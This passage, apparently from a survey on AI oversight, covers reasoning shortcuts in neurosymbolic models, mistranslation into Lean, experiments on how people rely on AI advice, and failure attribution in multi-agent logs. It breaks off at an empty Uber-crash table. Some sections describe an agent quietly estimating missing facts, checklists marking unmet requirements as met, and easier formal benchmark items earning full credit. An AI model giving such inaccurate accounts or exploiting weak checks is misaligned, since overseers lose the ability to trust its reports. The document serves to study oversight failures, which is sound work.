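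Checking that no two symbols can trade places does not show that the rules fix what each symbol means. Suppose three outputs should mean 0, 1 and 2, and the rules require only that each be one more than the output before it, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two meanings breaks a rule, but (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) satisfy the rules as well as (0, 1, 2) does.

The program found shortcuts in all eight benchmark tasks that Takemura and colleagues examined, and in six of the eight when each concept had to appear exactly once. For BDD-OIA, a task with real dashcam pictures and 21 concepts, it stopped counting at its limit of 10,000. They derived the rules for that task from a handful of artificial examples, so the full training data might exclude many of these shortcuts. The search took about half a second, but they proved that the general problem is coNP-complete, so a method that is fast for every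 set of rules is very unlikely to exist.

They also tried to remove the shortcuts by fixing the meaning of one output at a time. BDD-OIA needed all 21 of its outputs fixed, which amounts to telling the system what all its symbols mean. On two other tasks, shortcuts reportedly remained after 100 rounds. This is hard to understand, because those tasks have only 21 and eight outputs and each round should fix a new one. These two failures therefore deserve little weight.

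### How often networks learn shortcuts

A count shows only what a network could learn, so researchers also have to examine trained networks. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of neurosymbolic system to predict the sum of two handwritten digits, with every pair of digits in the training data. They kept training new models until they had 30 of each kind that fitted the labels nearly perfectly. When the network could process both digits together, between 83 and 100 percent of these models had learned a shortcut. On a second task, predicting whether three bits contain an odd number of ones, all of them had.

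In *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) compared the accuracy of labels and concepts on a wider set of tasks. The table gives F1 scores from both studies.

| Task | System | Labels | Concepts | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of two even or two odd digits | Semantic Loss | 0.99 | 0.002 | Marconato and colleagues |
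| The same | DeepProbLog | 0.94 | 0.06 | Bortolotti and colleagues |
| Patterns of coloured shapes | DeepProbLog | 0.87 | 0.25 | Bortolotti and colleagues |
| Simulated driving | DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | Bortolotti and colleagues |
| Real driving (BDD-OIA) | DeepProbLog | 0.71 | 0.39 | Marconato and colleagues |

The digit scores are the most striking. Random guessing among ten digits would score about 0.1, so a score of 0.002 means the network had its own consistent code, in which almost every digit stood for a different digit. The task makes this more likely because the training data contain only 16 of the 100 possible pairs.

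On real driving, part of the gap arises because the pictures are hard and some of the labels are poor. Even an extractor trained directly on concept labels scored only 0.60 on concepts, so the drop from 0.60 to 0.39 is a fairer measure of the damage from training on actions alone.

Explicit rules also did not reliably produce better concepts than an ordinary network. On the coloured shapes, the concepts that Bortolotti and colleagues extracted from a network without rules scored 0.33, compared with 0.25 for DeepProbLog. The extraction method adds noise, so the difference may not mean much, but it does not support the idea that rules force a network to learn what their symbols mean.

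They also tested the emergency exception on simulated driving. DeepProbLog's label score fell from 0.80 to 0.62. The label score of Logic Tensor Networks, a system that uses degrees of truth between 0 and 1, fell from 0.82 to 0.72. Hidden errors in the concepts would produce drops like these. But the study did not include a system with correct concepts for comparison, so it can't show how much of the drop those errors caused.

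### Remedies

Each remedy acts on one of the four causes, and the driving example shows how far each could go in principle.

| Remedy | Mappings that remain |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| Concept labels for pictures with only a pedestrian | 9 |
| Reconstruction of the picture | 6 |
| Training on the emergency rule as well | 4 |
| A separate detector for each concept | 1 |
| Concept labels for all situations | 1 |

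*Reconstruction* requires the system to redraw the input from its symbols, so two different situations can't share a combination of symbols. This rules out the shortcut that reports a red light for everything, but a system that swaps pedestrians and red lights can still redraw the picture. In the 2023 experiments on even and odd digits, reconstruction alone left concept scores at 0.001 or below. Reconstruction is also hard to apply to street scenes, where a decoder would have to redraw much more than the concepts.

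Separate detectors do much better when the training data are complete. If the pedestrian symbol can depend only on pedestrians and the red-light symbol only on red lights, the rule forces both to be right. When Marconato and colleagues made their networks process each digit separately, none of the models trained on complete data learned a shortcut. The networks in the even-and-odd experiment also processed digits separately, but they learned almost no correct concepts because the data left out so many pairs of digits. In a street scene, engineers would first have to isolate each object, and the tools for doing so also make mistakes.

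*Multi-task training*, in which one extractor has to serve several sets of rules, produced the best results in the 2023 study. Systems trained on a few sums of digits had concept scores of zero, while systems trained on the sums and products of the same digits scored between 0.983 and 0.998. The choice of examples still matters, because a network that read 4 as 5 and 5 as 4 would get both the sum of 9 and the product of 20 right. This contradicts the statement in Marconato and colleagues' survey that only the intended reading fits both the sums and the products of 4 and 5 and of 3 and 2. In the driving example, the four mappings that remain under the emergency rule include one that reports a red light whenever there is a pedestrian.

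*Concept supervision*, or training on concept labels, is the most direct remedy, but a few labels may help very little. With labels for only some of the digits, concept scores on the even-and-odd task were 0.001 for DeepProbLog, 0.002 for Logic Tensor Networks and 0.215 for Semantic Loss. Adding a penalty for using some symbols much more than others raised the scores to 0.88, 0.99 and 0.42. On real driving, concept labels raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 0.39 to 0.61 but lowered its label score from 0.71 to 0.68.

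In the worst case, a flexible network could match the concept labels on every annotated combination and still get the others wrong. With 21 yes-or-no concepts, there are about two million combinations, though many can't occur on a real road.

If shortcuts remain after all this, a system can at least represent uncertainty about its concepts, but ordinary neurosymbolic training tends to discourage this. Suppose the input doesn't settle whether an extractor's symbol for what is in the road should be "pedestrian" or "red light", either of which implies "stop", and the extractor gives each a probability of 0.5. If it treats them as independent, the probability of neither is 0.25, so "stop" gets only 0.75. Giving either symbol a probability of 1 would raise "stop" to 1, so training rewards certainty whether or not the symbol is right.

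Marconato and colleagues describe two ways around this problem. The first, bears, trains five to ten extractors, encourages them to learn different mappings, and averages their outputs. If one extractor labels a pedestrian as a red light and another doesn't, the average is uncertain, while a concept on which they all agree stays certain. A newer method, NeSyDM, trains a single extractor that can represent "one or the other, but not neither", and it matched or beat bears in experiments. Overseers can use either method to see which symbols to distrust, and engineers can use it to see which concepts most need labels from people. But agreement among the extractors is reassuring only if they cover the alternative mappings, since extractors that all learned the same shortcut would also produce a certain average.

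### Language models with solvers and proof checkers

When the input is text, a language model can translate the problem into a formal language, and a solver or proof checker does the reasoning. Lean, a widely used proof checker, accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules, so the proof is certain. But it proves only the formal statement, since the checker doesn't receive the original text. Errors can therefore enter through the neural network's output, as they did with the MRKL calculator.

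Suppose the sentence is "The car stops if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light", and the model translates only half of it: "If there is a pedestrian or a red light, the car stops". Someone then asks whether the rules allow the car to stop on an empty road at a green light. The solver finds no contradiction, so the answer is yes. That is correct for the formula, but the original sentence rules out such a stop. *StepFun-Formalizer*, a 2025 paper in which two Lean experts analyzed 100 statements written by models, lists the loss of one direction of an "if and only if" among the typical errors. *KELPS* (2025) gives a simpler example, in which a model wrote *a* instead of *a*².

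A checker catches some translation errors. *The Signal-Coverage Matrix* (2026) separates errors of form, which Lean rejects, from errors of meaning, which it does not detect. For example, Lean rejects a statement that uses the name "Solvable" because its library calls the property "IsSolvable". But the study also found that one of a benchmark's reference theorems, meant to be the correct translation, was about a different sum from the one in the original problem.

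In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026), language models write the rules, so this problem can also arise in the inference layer. The system returns error codes so that the model can correct faults such as a clause without an end marker, a concept number outside the permitted range, or a program that crashes or runs too long. A formula that used the pedestrian's number for the red light would trigger none of these codes. If the extractor had also learned a shortcut, the symbols and the rules could both be wrong even though the solver worked correctly.

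Recent audits show that formal statements that researchers have published as correct can still have the wrong meaning. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) used AI agents to audit a benchmark of programming tasks, each with a reference specification in Lean of what the program should do. The agents flagged 80 of the 161 specifications at least once. Of these, 48 involved peculiarities of Lean, such as the difference between natural numbers and integers (for natural numbers, Lean evaluates 2 − 3 as 0). In 21 cases, the specification reflected a misreading of the task. Some flags are debatable because the task itself was ambiguous. For example, one task required dates in the form mm-dd-yyyy without specifying whether a single-digit month was acceptable.

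*AuXSpec* (2026) reports a much lower figure, with errors in 31 problems, or 1.0 percent. Each problem has two formal versions of what a program's output must satisfy, one of which a computer can run. The team found the errors by trying to prove that the two versions agree on every valid input. In 26 of the 31 problems, the team found an input on which the versions disagreed. This method can't detect a misunderstanding that both versions share, so people also compared each version with the original description.

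The two figures measure different things, and neither measures how often a language model's mistranslations get past a solver and produce a wrong answer. But they do show that a formal statement can look authoritative and still be wrong. Such errors also affect test scores. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found that some problems in a well-known mathematics benchmark had formal versions far easier than the originals, for instance because they left out part of the question or added a helpful assumption. A model that gives a valid proof of the easier version gets full credit.

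An overseer is still better off here than with the driving system, because someone who knows the formal language can read the translation and compare it with the original sentence. Nobody can check a mapping from pixels to symbols in this way. The comparison takes skill, since *FormalRx* (2026) distinguishes 29 types of error, including a weakened "for all", a missing premise and a confusion of units. *FormalRx* trains a language model to find and correct such errors. This could save experts a lot of time, but it means that another neural network checks the one step that the solver can't certify.

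## Experiments on how people use component-level information

An accurate record of which components acted helps an overseer only if the overseer can use it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) treats an explanation's usefulness as separate from its faithfulness and plausibility.

Experiments have measured at least three outcomes: whether people feel that they understand a system, whether they can predict what it will do, and whether they show *appropriate reliance*, which means following the system's advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Someone who reads "calculator" in a log could feel that they understand the answer, but fail to predict that the system will get the next question wrong, and accept a wrong total.

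### Clear steps, unpredicted failures

Developers had often called networks of named modules interpretable without testing the claim on people. Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018) ran an early direct test in *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks*. Their network answered questions about computer-drawn scenes of simple shapes, such as whether any spheres are to the left of a small gray block. At each step, it selected a module such as "find" or "compare". One version was trained to imitate module sequences written by people, and another learned its own. For comparison, they used MAC, a network that also works in steps but uses the same unit for every step.

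Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw which parts of the picture and which words the network focused on at each step. For the modular versions, they also saw the name of the chosen module. They rated 200 examples from each network on a scale from 1 (unclear) to 4 (clear). In a separate test, the researchers hid the network's final answer and asked workers to predict whether it was correct. Half of the 200 examples were failures, so guessing would score 50 percent.

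| Network | Clarity | Correct predictions (%) | 95% interval | Network's own accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modules, human-written sequences | 3.47 | 54.5 | 47.6 to 61.4 | 96.5 |
| Modules, own sequences | 3.33 | 62.5 | 55.8 to 69.2 | 93.0 |
| No modules (MAC) | 2.46 | 56.5 | 49.6 to 63.4 | 98.9 |

People found the modular networks' steps much clearer than MAC's, though this may be partly because MAC always took 12 steps and the modular networks averaged fewer. The prediction results are weaker. Workers reliably beat guessing only for the version that worked out its own sequences, and the interval for that version overlaps the other two.

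People were worst at predicting the version they found clearest. Hu and colleagues suspect that imitation taught it to produce intuitive sequences that didn't match how it solved the problem, while training shaped the other version's sequences only to get the answer right. This explanation is plausible, since later tests showed that modules often don't do their named jobs, but the data support it only weakly. The gap is 16 predictions out of 200, and a 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 18 percentage points. Nobody measured whether either version's modules did what their names suggest. The workers also judged each network on its own failures, and the imitating version failed half as often, so its failures may have been harder to spot.

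Even with a score of 62.5 percent, workers could not flag failures reliably. The version with that score gets about 70 of every 1,000 questions wrong. If workers recognized failures and successes equally well, they would flag 44 of those 70 failures, along with 349 correct answers.

### Pilots who can see the active mode

Airline pilots have worked for decades with automation that displays which of its parts are in control. These parts include the autopilot's many *modes*, such as one for following a programmed route and another for changing altitude. Pilots still commonly ask what the automation is doing, why it did that and what it will do next, and the display directly answers only part of the first question.

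In the early 1990s, researchers tested 20 airline pilots on a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen of them had experience with this type of cockpit, about 1,000 hours on average, and the other six were finishing their training on it. Most handled the routine tasks well, but unusual situations revealed large gaps in what they knew:

- The researchers asked how the pilots would abort a takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle pushes the levers forward again unless the pilot disconnects it. Sixteen of the 20 left out that step.
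- Only five pilots could name both of the throttle modes that the display would show during takeoff.
- When the researchers cut the signal that guides the descent, some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display from which the indicator had vanished.

A mode label is in some ways better than an MoE routing record, because engineers designed the mode and a manual describes its function. But to predict the aircraft's behavior, a pilot also has to know what that mode does at the current speed and altitude and what will make it change, and some modes change without any command from the pilot. Several participants said after the flight that they had never realized they lacked this knowledge.

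The experiment shows that trained professionals can have an accurate label in front of them and still fail to predict what the labeled component will do. It doesn't show that the mode display was useless, because there was no comparison group without it. Pilots would probably have done worse without the display. The problem has persisted, and RASG-PA (2022), a pan-American aviation safety group, issued an advisory to remind airlines how important it is for crews to know which mode is active.

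### Accepting advice and judging it

MYCIN could show doctors the rules it had applied but not the medical reasons behind them. *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (Ye and Johnson, 1995) tested both kinds of explanation in a simulated expert system for auditing. Twenty practicing auditors evaluated the system's conclusions and were given traces of its reasoning, justifications for that reasoning, and accounts of its overall strategy. Explanations made the advice more acceptable, and justifications changed the auditors' attitudes the most.

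This fits Clancey's observation that people want to know the reason for a rule. But the experiment measured acceptance, and a persuasive justification for a wrong conclusion would also increase acceptance. Ye and Johnson expected their results to apply in other fields where people can't readily check whether a decision was correct, and misplaced acceptance is hardest to detect in those fields.

To separate good judgment from mere acceptance, researchers can ask people to decide alone, show them the AI's advice and let them decide again. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, describe two measures based on this procedure:

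reliance on the AI = wrong first answers changed to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

self-reliance = right first answers kept ÷ all cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

An explanation that improves judgment should raise one of these measures without lowering the other, while one that only persuades will raise the first and lower the second. In an experiment with 274 participants, Casolin and colleagues found no benefit from any style of explanation over advice alone. Explanations that included similar examples seemed to make the model's predictions easier to interpret, but people who saw them relied more on wrong advice.

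### Advice split into its parts

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested whether people rely on AI advice more appropriately when they can see separate assessments based on different kinds of data. They asked 240 adults in Germany and Austria to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. The participants had experience buying or evaluating used cars, but none were professional dealers or appraisers. Each participant judged 16 real listings with photographs and specifications. Three car experts supplied the correct answers, and the AI's overall advice was right for 75 percent of the listings.

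The researchers randomly assigned 60 people to each of four displays. Everyone saw the overall advice. Some also saw one assessment based on the photographs and another based on the specifications, and some saw written explanations.

| Display | Followed right advice (%) | Overrode wrong advice (%) | Correct decisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice only | 68 | 44 | 61.8 |
| With separate assessments | 72 | 36 | 63.1 |
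| With an explanation | 72 | 40 | 63.9 |
| With both | 77 | 35 | 66.9 |

The share of correct decisions, which the study uses as its measure of appropriate reliance, rose from 61.8 to 66.9 percent. This was mostly because people agreed with the AI more often, not because they judged its advice better. Between the plainest display and the richest, they became 9.6 percentage points more likely to follow right advice and 8.4 points more likely to follow wrong advice.

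Agreeing more often improved their results because the AI was better at the task than they were:

correct decisions = 0.75 × share of right advice followed + 0.25 × share of wrong advice overridden

Someone who followed every piece of advice without looking at the cars would have been right 75 percent of the time, more often than any of the four groups. If the AI were right less than about 47 percent of the time, then at the rates in the table, people would make fewer correct decisions with the richest display than with the plainest.

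Separate assessments raised the share of correct decisions by 2.2 points, averaged over the displays with and without explanations, but this increase was not statistically significant. Explanations raised it by 2.9 points, averaged over the displays with and without separate assessments, and this increase was significant on the study's one-sided test. Neither measurably improved people's ability to tell right advice from wrong, though the study could have missed a modest improvement because each person saw only four listings with wrong advice. Participants also didn't decide on their own before seeing the AI's advice, so the study can't show how often those who agreed with the AI would have reached the same answer anyway. The comparison between the four displays is still fair because participants were randomly assigned to them.

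Mishra and colleagues cite a similar result for systems that first identify human-readable concepts, as the extractor in a neurosymbolic system does. When Furby and colleagues showed people such a model's intermediate concepts, people agreed with the model more but were no more accurate.

### Agreement as a persuasive cue

Seeing the separate assessments changed people's behavior mainly when the photographs and the specifications led to the same verdict. In those cases, it raised the share of right advice people followed from 70.8 to 80.0 percent, but lowered the share of wrong advice they overrode from 37.5 to 25.0 percent. When the verdicts conflicted, the share of right advice followed rose only from 68.8 to 69.4 percent, and the share of wrong advice overridden from 46.2 to 46.7 percent.

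The researchers had chosen the listings so that the AI was right equally often whether its assessments agreed or not. The participants didn't know this and received no feedback that could have taught them. Their reaction was understandable, because in everyday life two sources that agree are often more reliable than one. The study can't show whether people would learn to use disagreement in a system where it does predict mistakes.

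The two assessments were less independent than they looked, because both came from the same language model, GPT-5.1, and could share its errors. The researchers queried the model once with the photographs, once with the specifications and once with everything. The overall advice was the answer to the third query and was not built from the other two answers, but a participant could easily have taken the two assessments for a breakdown of it.

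This problem can also arise in teams of agents. If three agents approve a document but all run on the same model and read the same faulty source, their agreement is worth much less than three independent checks. *Less Interaction But More Explanation* (2026) recommends telling users whether agents were independent and how the system resolved their disagreements. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, and telling people what a conflict implies about the advice's reliability. Their experiment did not test such a display, so whether it would help is unknown.

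Visible conflict can also make people too skeptical. In an experiment by Lu and colleagues that Mishra and colleagues describe, a disagreeing second opinion made people rely less on the AI whether or not it was right. A contradiction within one explanation seems to work better. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) gave people a language model's answers to use in a question-answering task. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained statements that couldn't all be true, and Mishra and colleagues report that such inconsistencies reduced reliance specifically on wrong answers. A reader who notices a contradiction knows that at least one statement in the explanation is false, but when two assessments differ, the reader still has to work out which one to believe.

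### Steps that people can check

Information about a system's steps has helped people detect wrong advice in some conditions. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) studied 233 people who checked factual claims with an AI system. One claim was that GATS is a treaty that extends the multilateral trading system to services, and that every member of the World Trade Organization is a party to it. The system split this claim into three, retrieved documents about each, judged each and combined the results. Some participants worked through the same steps as the AI, with the documents it had retrieved.

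These participants did no better overall than people who checked each claim in one step, but they did better when the AI's advice was misleading. The method seemed to work when people gave weight to the intermediate steps. It also made people rely less on the AI in general, so they could reject good advice. Results got worse when the researchers asked participants to consider how useful each document was, and He and colleagues think the extra work overloaded the participants.

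One likely reason the result differs from the car study's is that a document about GATS is evidence about the claim, whereas a verdict of "reasonable" based on photographs is another conclusion, which a person can only accept or reject without redoing the appraisal. Casolin and colleagues describe related work by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the consequences of a mistake. Their five studies found evidence that explanations reduce reliance on wrong advice when the explanations are easy to understand, and that people use explanations more when good performance pays.

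In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people who checked the work of Magentic-UI, an AI agent that uses a web browser. One task was to find out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The agent lists each action it takes, with screenshots. Yet 10 of 12 completed attempts at this task ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of those six participants noticed.

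The team then asked 12 people to judge finished answers using three kinds of summary. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a text linked its statements to screenshots, and a checklist showed which requirements the answer met and what the agent had assumed. People recognized 39 percent of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52 percent with the linked text and 65 percent with the checklist. The flowchart is closest to a record of which component acted, and people who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. But people used each summary on different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap.

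A final study with 12 other people combined the checklist with the full list of actions. Correct judgments rose from 35 to 37 out of 48, too small a change to mean much. Judging from the published averages, people missed 11 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. But the average confidence of those who missed them rose from 3.6 with the old interface to 4.8 with the new one, on a seven-point scale. The checklist may have contributed, because it showed a green check mark whenever the agent had recorded a requirement as met, even if it wasn't.

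### How far these tasks resemble real oversight

None of these experiments showed people which experts an MoE model had selected. Participants saw module names, verdicts, documents or descriptions of actions, all of which are easier to understand than an expert's number. A list of expert numbers would probably help an untrained person less, though it might also be less persuasive.

The AI in these experiments also made errors far more often than a good system normally would. It was wrong in a quarter of the car listings, half of the examples in the prediction test and two-thirds of the tasks used to compare summaries. People tend to check less after a run of good results. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one of whom described handing work over once the system had proved itself. People may therefore find a smaller share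 of errors at work than in the laboratory. But a professional overseer may have more training, more time and better tools than most of these participants had.

Dissanayake and colleagues came closer to everyday work by having 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code either was correct, had a hidden defect that passed the available checks, or had a defect that made a check fail. Participants readily caught the visible failures. They often missed the hidden defects while feeling very confident, because they ran generic checks or misread evidence of the defect.

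*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes research in which experienced developers also took shortcuts. They treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. A plan can be a sensible place to start, but it is written before the agent runs into any obstacles.

Timing is another difference. In the car study and the comparisons of summaries, people could examine the advice before anything depended on it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) points out that agents increasingly carry out many steps in the background, and may return control to users only after an action with serious consequences has begun or finished. Even a readable record then comes too late to prevent the damage, though it may help people repair it.

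The most important difference may be that advanced AI will often know more than its overseer. The car study already has a mild version of this problem, since its participants would have scored best by never overriding the AI. As AI systems improve, any display that persuades people to stop objecting will increasingly score well on average accuracy, even if it makes them worse at catching rare and serious mistakes. A better test for oversight is the share of wrong advice that people override. In the car study, people overrode 35 percent of wrong advice with the richest display and 44 percent with the plainest, although a difference of that size could be due to chance.

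## Failure logs and accident reports from multi-part systems

Logs from teams of AI agents are far easier to read than an MoE model's routing record, because each entry names the agent that acted and usually includes its message in plain words. If knowing who acted were enough to explain a failure, it should be enough here. Several research groups have tested this by asking people and language models to read logs of failed runs and name the agent and step responsible.

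### Naming the agent and the step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 logs from 127 multi-agent systems that failed at tasks such as finding a fact on the web. Three experts marked the *decisive error* in each log, meaning the earliest action whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. They spent 84 hours on this and were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their own labels.

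GPT-4o, acting as the judge, was best at naming the right agent when it read the whole log at once (53.5 percent of cases) and best at naming the right step when it read the log one step at a time (14.2 percent). When it read the whole log at once, it named the right step only 8.7 percent of the time on average, which is worse than picking a step at random (11.6 percent).

Later studies report higher scores. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failures and recorded each agent's inputs and outputs. Without the inputs and the description of the system, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 66 to 54 percent in identifying the agent at fault and from 30 to 17 percent in identifying the step. Letting the judge rerun a few steps with the suspected mistake corrected helped slightly. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*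 (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5, on Who&When logs.

| Study | Logs | Judge | Right agent (%) | Right step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Who&When | GPT-4o, best procedure for each | 53.5 | 14.2 |
| Chen and colleagues | Logs with inputs | GPT-4o | 65.9 | 30.3 |
| Chen and colleagues | The same, with reruns | GPT-4o | 66.7 | 33.3 |
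| Zheng and colleagues | Who&When, short logs | Claude Opus 5 | 66.7 | 50.8 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Who&When, long logs | Claude Opus 5 | 82.1 | 35.7 |

The last two rows seem to be based on only 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so a single long log accounts for 3.6 percentage points.

### Why the agent is easier to name

A judge that names the right step has also named the right agent, but a judge can name the right agent and still pick the wrong step. Suppose a log has 30 steps, and a browsing agent took 15 of them, including the bad one. A judge that blames the browsing agent and picks one of its steps at random will get the agent right every time and the step right once in 15. On the long logs, Claude Opus 5's scores correspond to naming the right agent in 23 of 28 cases and the right step in 10. So in 13 of the 23 cases where it blamed the right agent, it picked the wrong step.

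Errors are also easier to notice after they have spread. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a wrong click at step 12 opened an irrelevant page, and the agents spent later steps trying and failing to recover. A judge looking for the step that seems most wrong will tend to choose a later one, which may well belong to the agent that made the original error. In *DataTrace* (2026), a test in which AI agents trace faults back to their source, GPT-5 found the source 88 percent of the time when it was one link away from the visible symptom and 67 percent when it was three links away.

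Telling that something went wrong is even easier. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 detected failed programming runs with an F1 of 0.70 but found the exact first mistake in only 22 percent of them. The log may not contain the mistake at all. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) points out that many commercial models hide their reasoning, so an error may occur in that reasoning and become visible only later.

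A repair team can use the agent's name to decide whose instructions and tools to examine. The team still has to find out what went wrong, since the agent might have misread a page or correctly followed a bad order. Over many failures, the names can be enough to set priorities. Zhang and colleagues found that all three of their procedures correctly identified the agent most often at fault in one system, although none was reliable on a single log. Routing counts are similarly useful over many cases but unreliable for a single one.

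### Disagreement about who was responsible

Some of the judges' apparent errors come from the answer key, because reasonable rules for assigning blame can give different answers for the same log. Suppose a research agent invents a fact, and a checking agent fails to catch it two steps later. Zhang and colleagues would blame the research agent, because its error came first and correcting it would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues blame the step at which failure became inevitable. They would choose the checking agent's step, because the run was recoverable until then.

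People also disagree when they apply the same rule. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the annotators' initial agreement was 0.72 on agents and 0.64 on steps, where 1 is perfect. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts could blame as many steps as they liked in each of 289 logs. Of the steps that at least one expert blamed, 16.2 percent were blamed by all three and 56.1 percent by only one. The paper concludes that a failure can have several valid attributions. That is plausible, though some of the disagreement may only mean that one expert was stricter than another. Language models disagree too. In *ReCast* (2026), three of them agreed on the step in 766 of 1,496 failed runs.

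Ma, Zhang and colleagues (*DoVer*, 2025) re-examined 29 of the Who&When cases and judged the official label uncertain in 14. In one case, a coordinating agent told a browsing agent to click on a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked on an unrelated control instead of reporting the problem, so blaming either agent alone would be arbitrary. Ma and colleagues also found that several corrections could each rescue the same failed run. GPT-5 chose the officially labeled step in 53 percent of the clear cases but only 7 percent of the uncertain ones.

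Researchers can avoid debatable labels by planting an error at a known step, but a judge may then find the error for the wrong reason. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined a set of runs in which the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped at the planted error. A rule that picked the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7 percent of the time, compared with 58.8 percent for GPT-4.1. Small models trained on these labels scored nearly 100 percent, then lost 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error. Judges that had not been trained on the labels lost at most nine points after the same change.

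Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failures of customer-service agents and looked for the earliest action after which the task could no longer succeed. Only 66 of the failures had one. In most of the others, the agent stopped while success was still possible. For those, the benchmark instead uses the point where the agent gave up, usually at the end. Always choosing the last step is therefore right 67 to 96 percent of the time, but it does little better than chance on the failures with a confirmed decisive step.

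### Measuring where a run was lost

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, replaced the reader's judgment with an experiment. They restarted a single coding agent many times from successive points in its own failed runs and recorded how often it went on to succeed. Each step's share of the responsibility is then

share = (chance of success before the step − chance after it) ÷ chance at the start

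If the chance starts at 0.6 and falls to 0.5, then 0.1, then 0 over three steps, their shares are 1/6, 4/6 and 1/6.

In 30 of the 47 failed runs, no single step accounted for half of the loss. When one step mattered most, it often looked harmless. In one run, the agent searched for a file and turned to the wrong part of the program. The agent succeeded in nine of 32 restarts from just before that search and in none of the 32 from just after it.

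Four language models, including GPT-6 Astra, read the logs and gave 162 labels for the step where the first mistake occurred. At 107 of the labeled steps, the agent's chance of success didn't fall, and only seven labels matched the step with the largest drop. The low number of matches is weaker evidence against the labels than it seems, because even the full procedure identified the exact step with the largest drop in only 28 percent of simulations, due to noise in small samples.

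A step can also be a mistake without lowering the chance of success. If the agent nearly always makes that mistake at that point, its chance is already low beforehand. The method measures where this agent lost its chance, which need not be where a better agent would have acted differently. The point where this agent lost its chance is the right thing to measure for deciding when to restart. Shen and colleagues estimated that restarting at the best measured point would raise the success rate from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting at the step a judge labeled would lower it by 0.03 to 0.08.

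### When two parts share the blame

Blame can be unclear even when a system has only two parts and a perfect log. Suppose a car's detector reports an obstacle with a confidence of 0.4, and its planner brakes only at 0.5 or above. The car doesn't brake, and it crashes.

| Change | Detector's confidence | Planner's threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.5 | Crash |
| More confident detector | 0.6 | 0.5 | Car brakes |
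| More cautious planner | 0.4 | 0.3 | Car brakes |

Either change prevents the crash, so both parts made a decisive error by Zhang and colleagues' test. Under their rule of blaming the earliest error, they would blame the detector, but only because it runs first.

To learn more, an investigator needs facts from outside the log, such as how often the objects that the detector scores at 0.4 turn out to be real obstacles. If 40 of every 100 are real, the score was accurate, and the planner failed to respond to a 40 percent chance of a collision. If 95 of every 100 are real, the score was far too low.

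The investigator can also ask whether the threshold made sense. Braking is worthwhile when the chance of an obstacle exceeds

cost of a needless stop ÷ (cost of a needless stop + cost of a crash)

A threshold of 0.5 is right only if a crash and a needless stop are equally bad. If a crash is 99 times as bad, the threshold should be 0.01. So the planner can be at fault even if the detector is too.

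Repairing the part that seems at fault may not help. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) studied a system that captions pictures. One component listed words that fitted the picture, another composed sentences from them, and a third ranked the sentences. The researchers had people correct one component's output, ran the rest of the system on the corrected version, and had people judge the resulting captions. Improving one component sometimes made the final caption worse.

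This can happen when two errors cancel out. Suppose a car needs 40 metres to stop, and its detector reports every obstacle as 10 metres closer than it is. The planner starts braking when the reported distance falls to 30 metres, so the car stops just in time. If engineers correct the detector, the car will start braking at a true distance of 30 metres and hit the obstacle. The log will then show an accurate detector and a late planner, although only the detector changed.

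### The Uber crash

In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle under computer control struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019), in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the vehicle's data.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
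|---|---|
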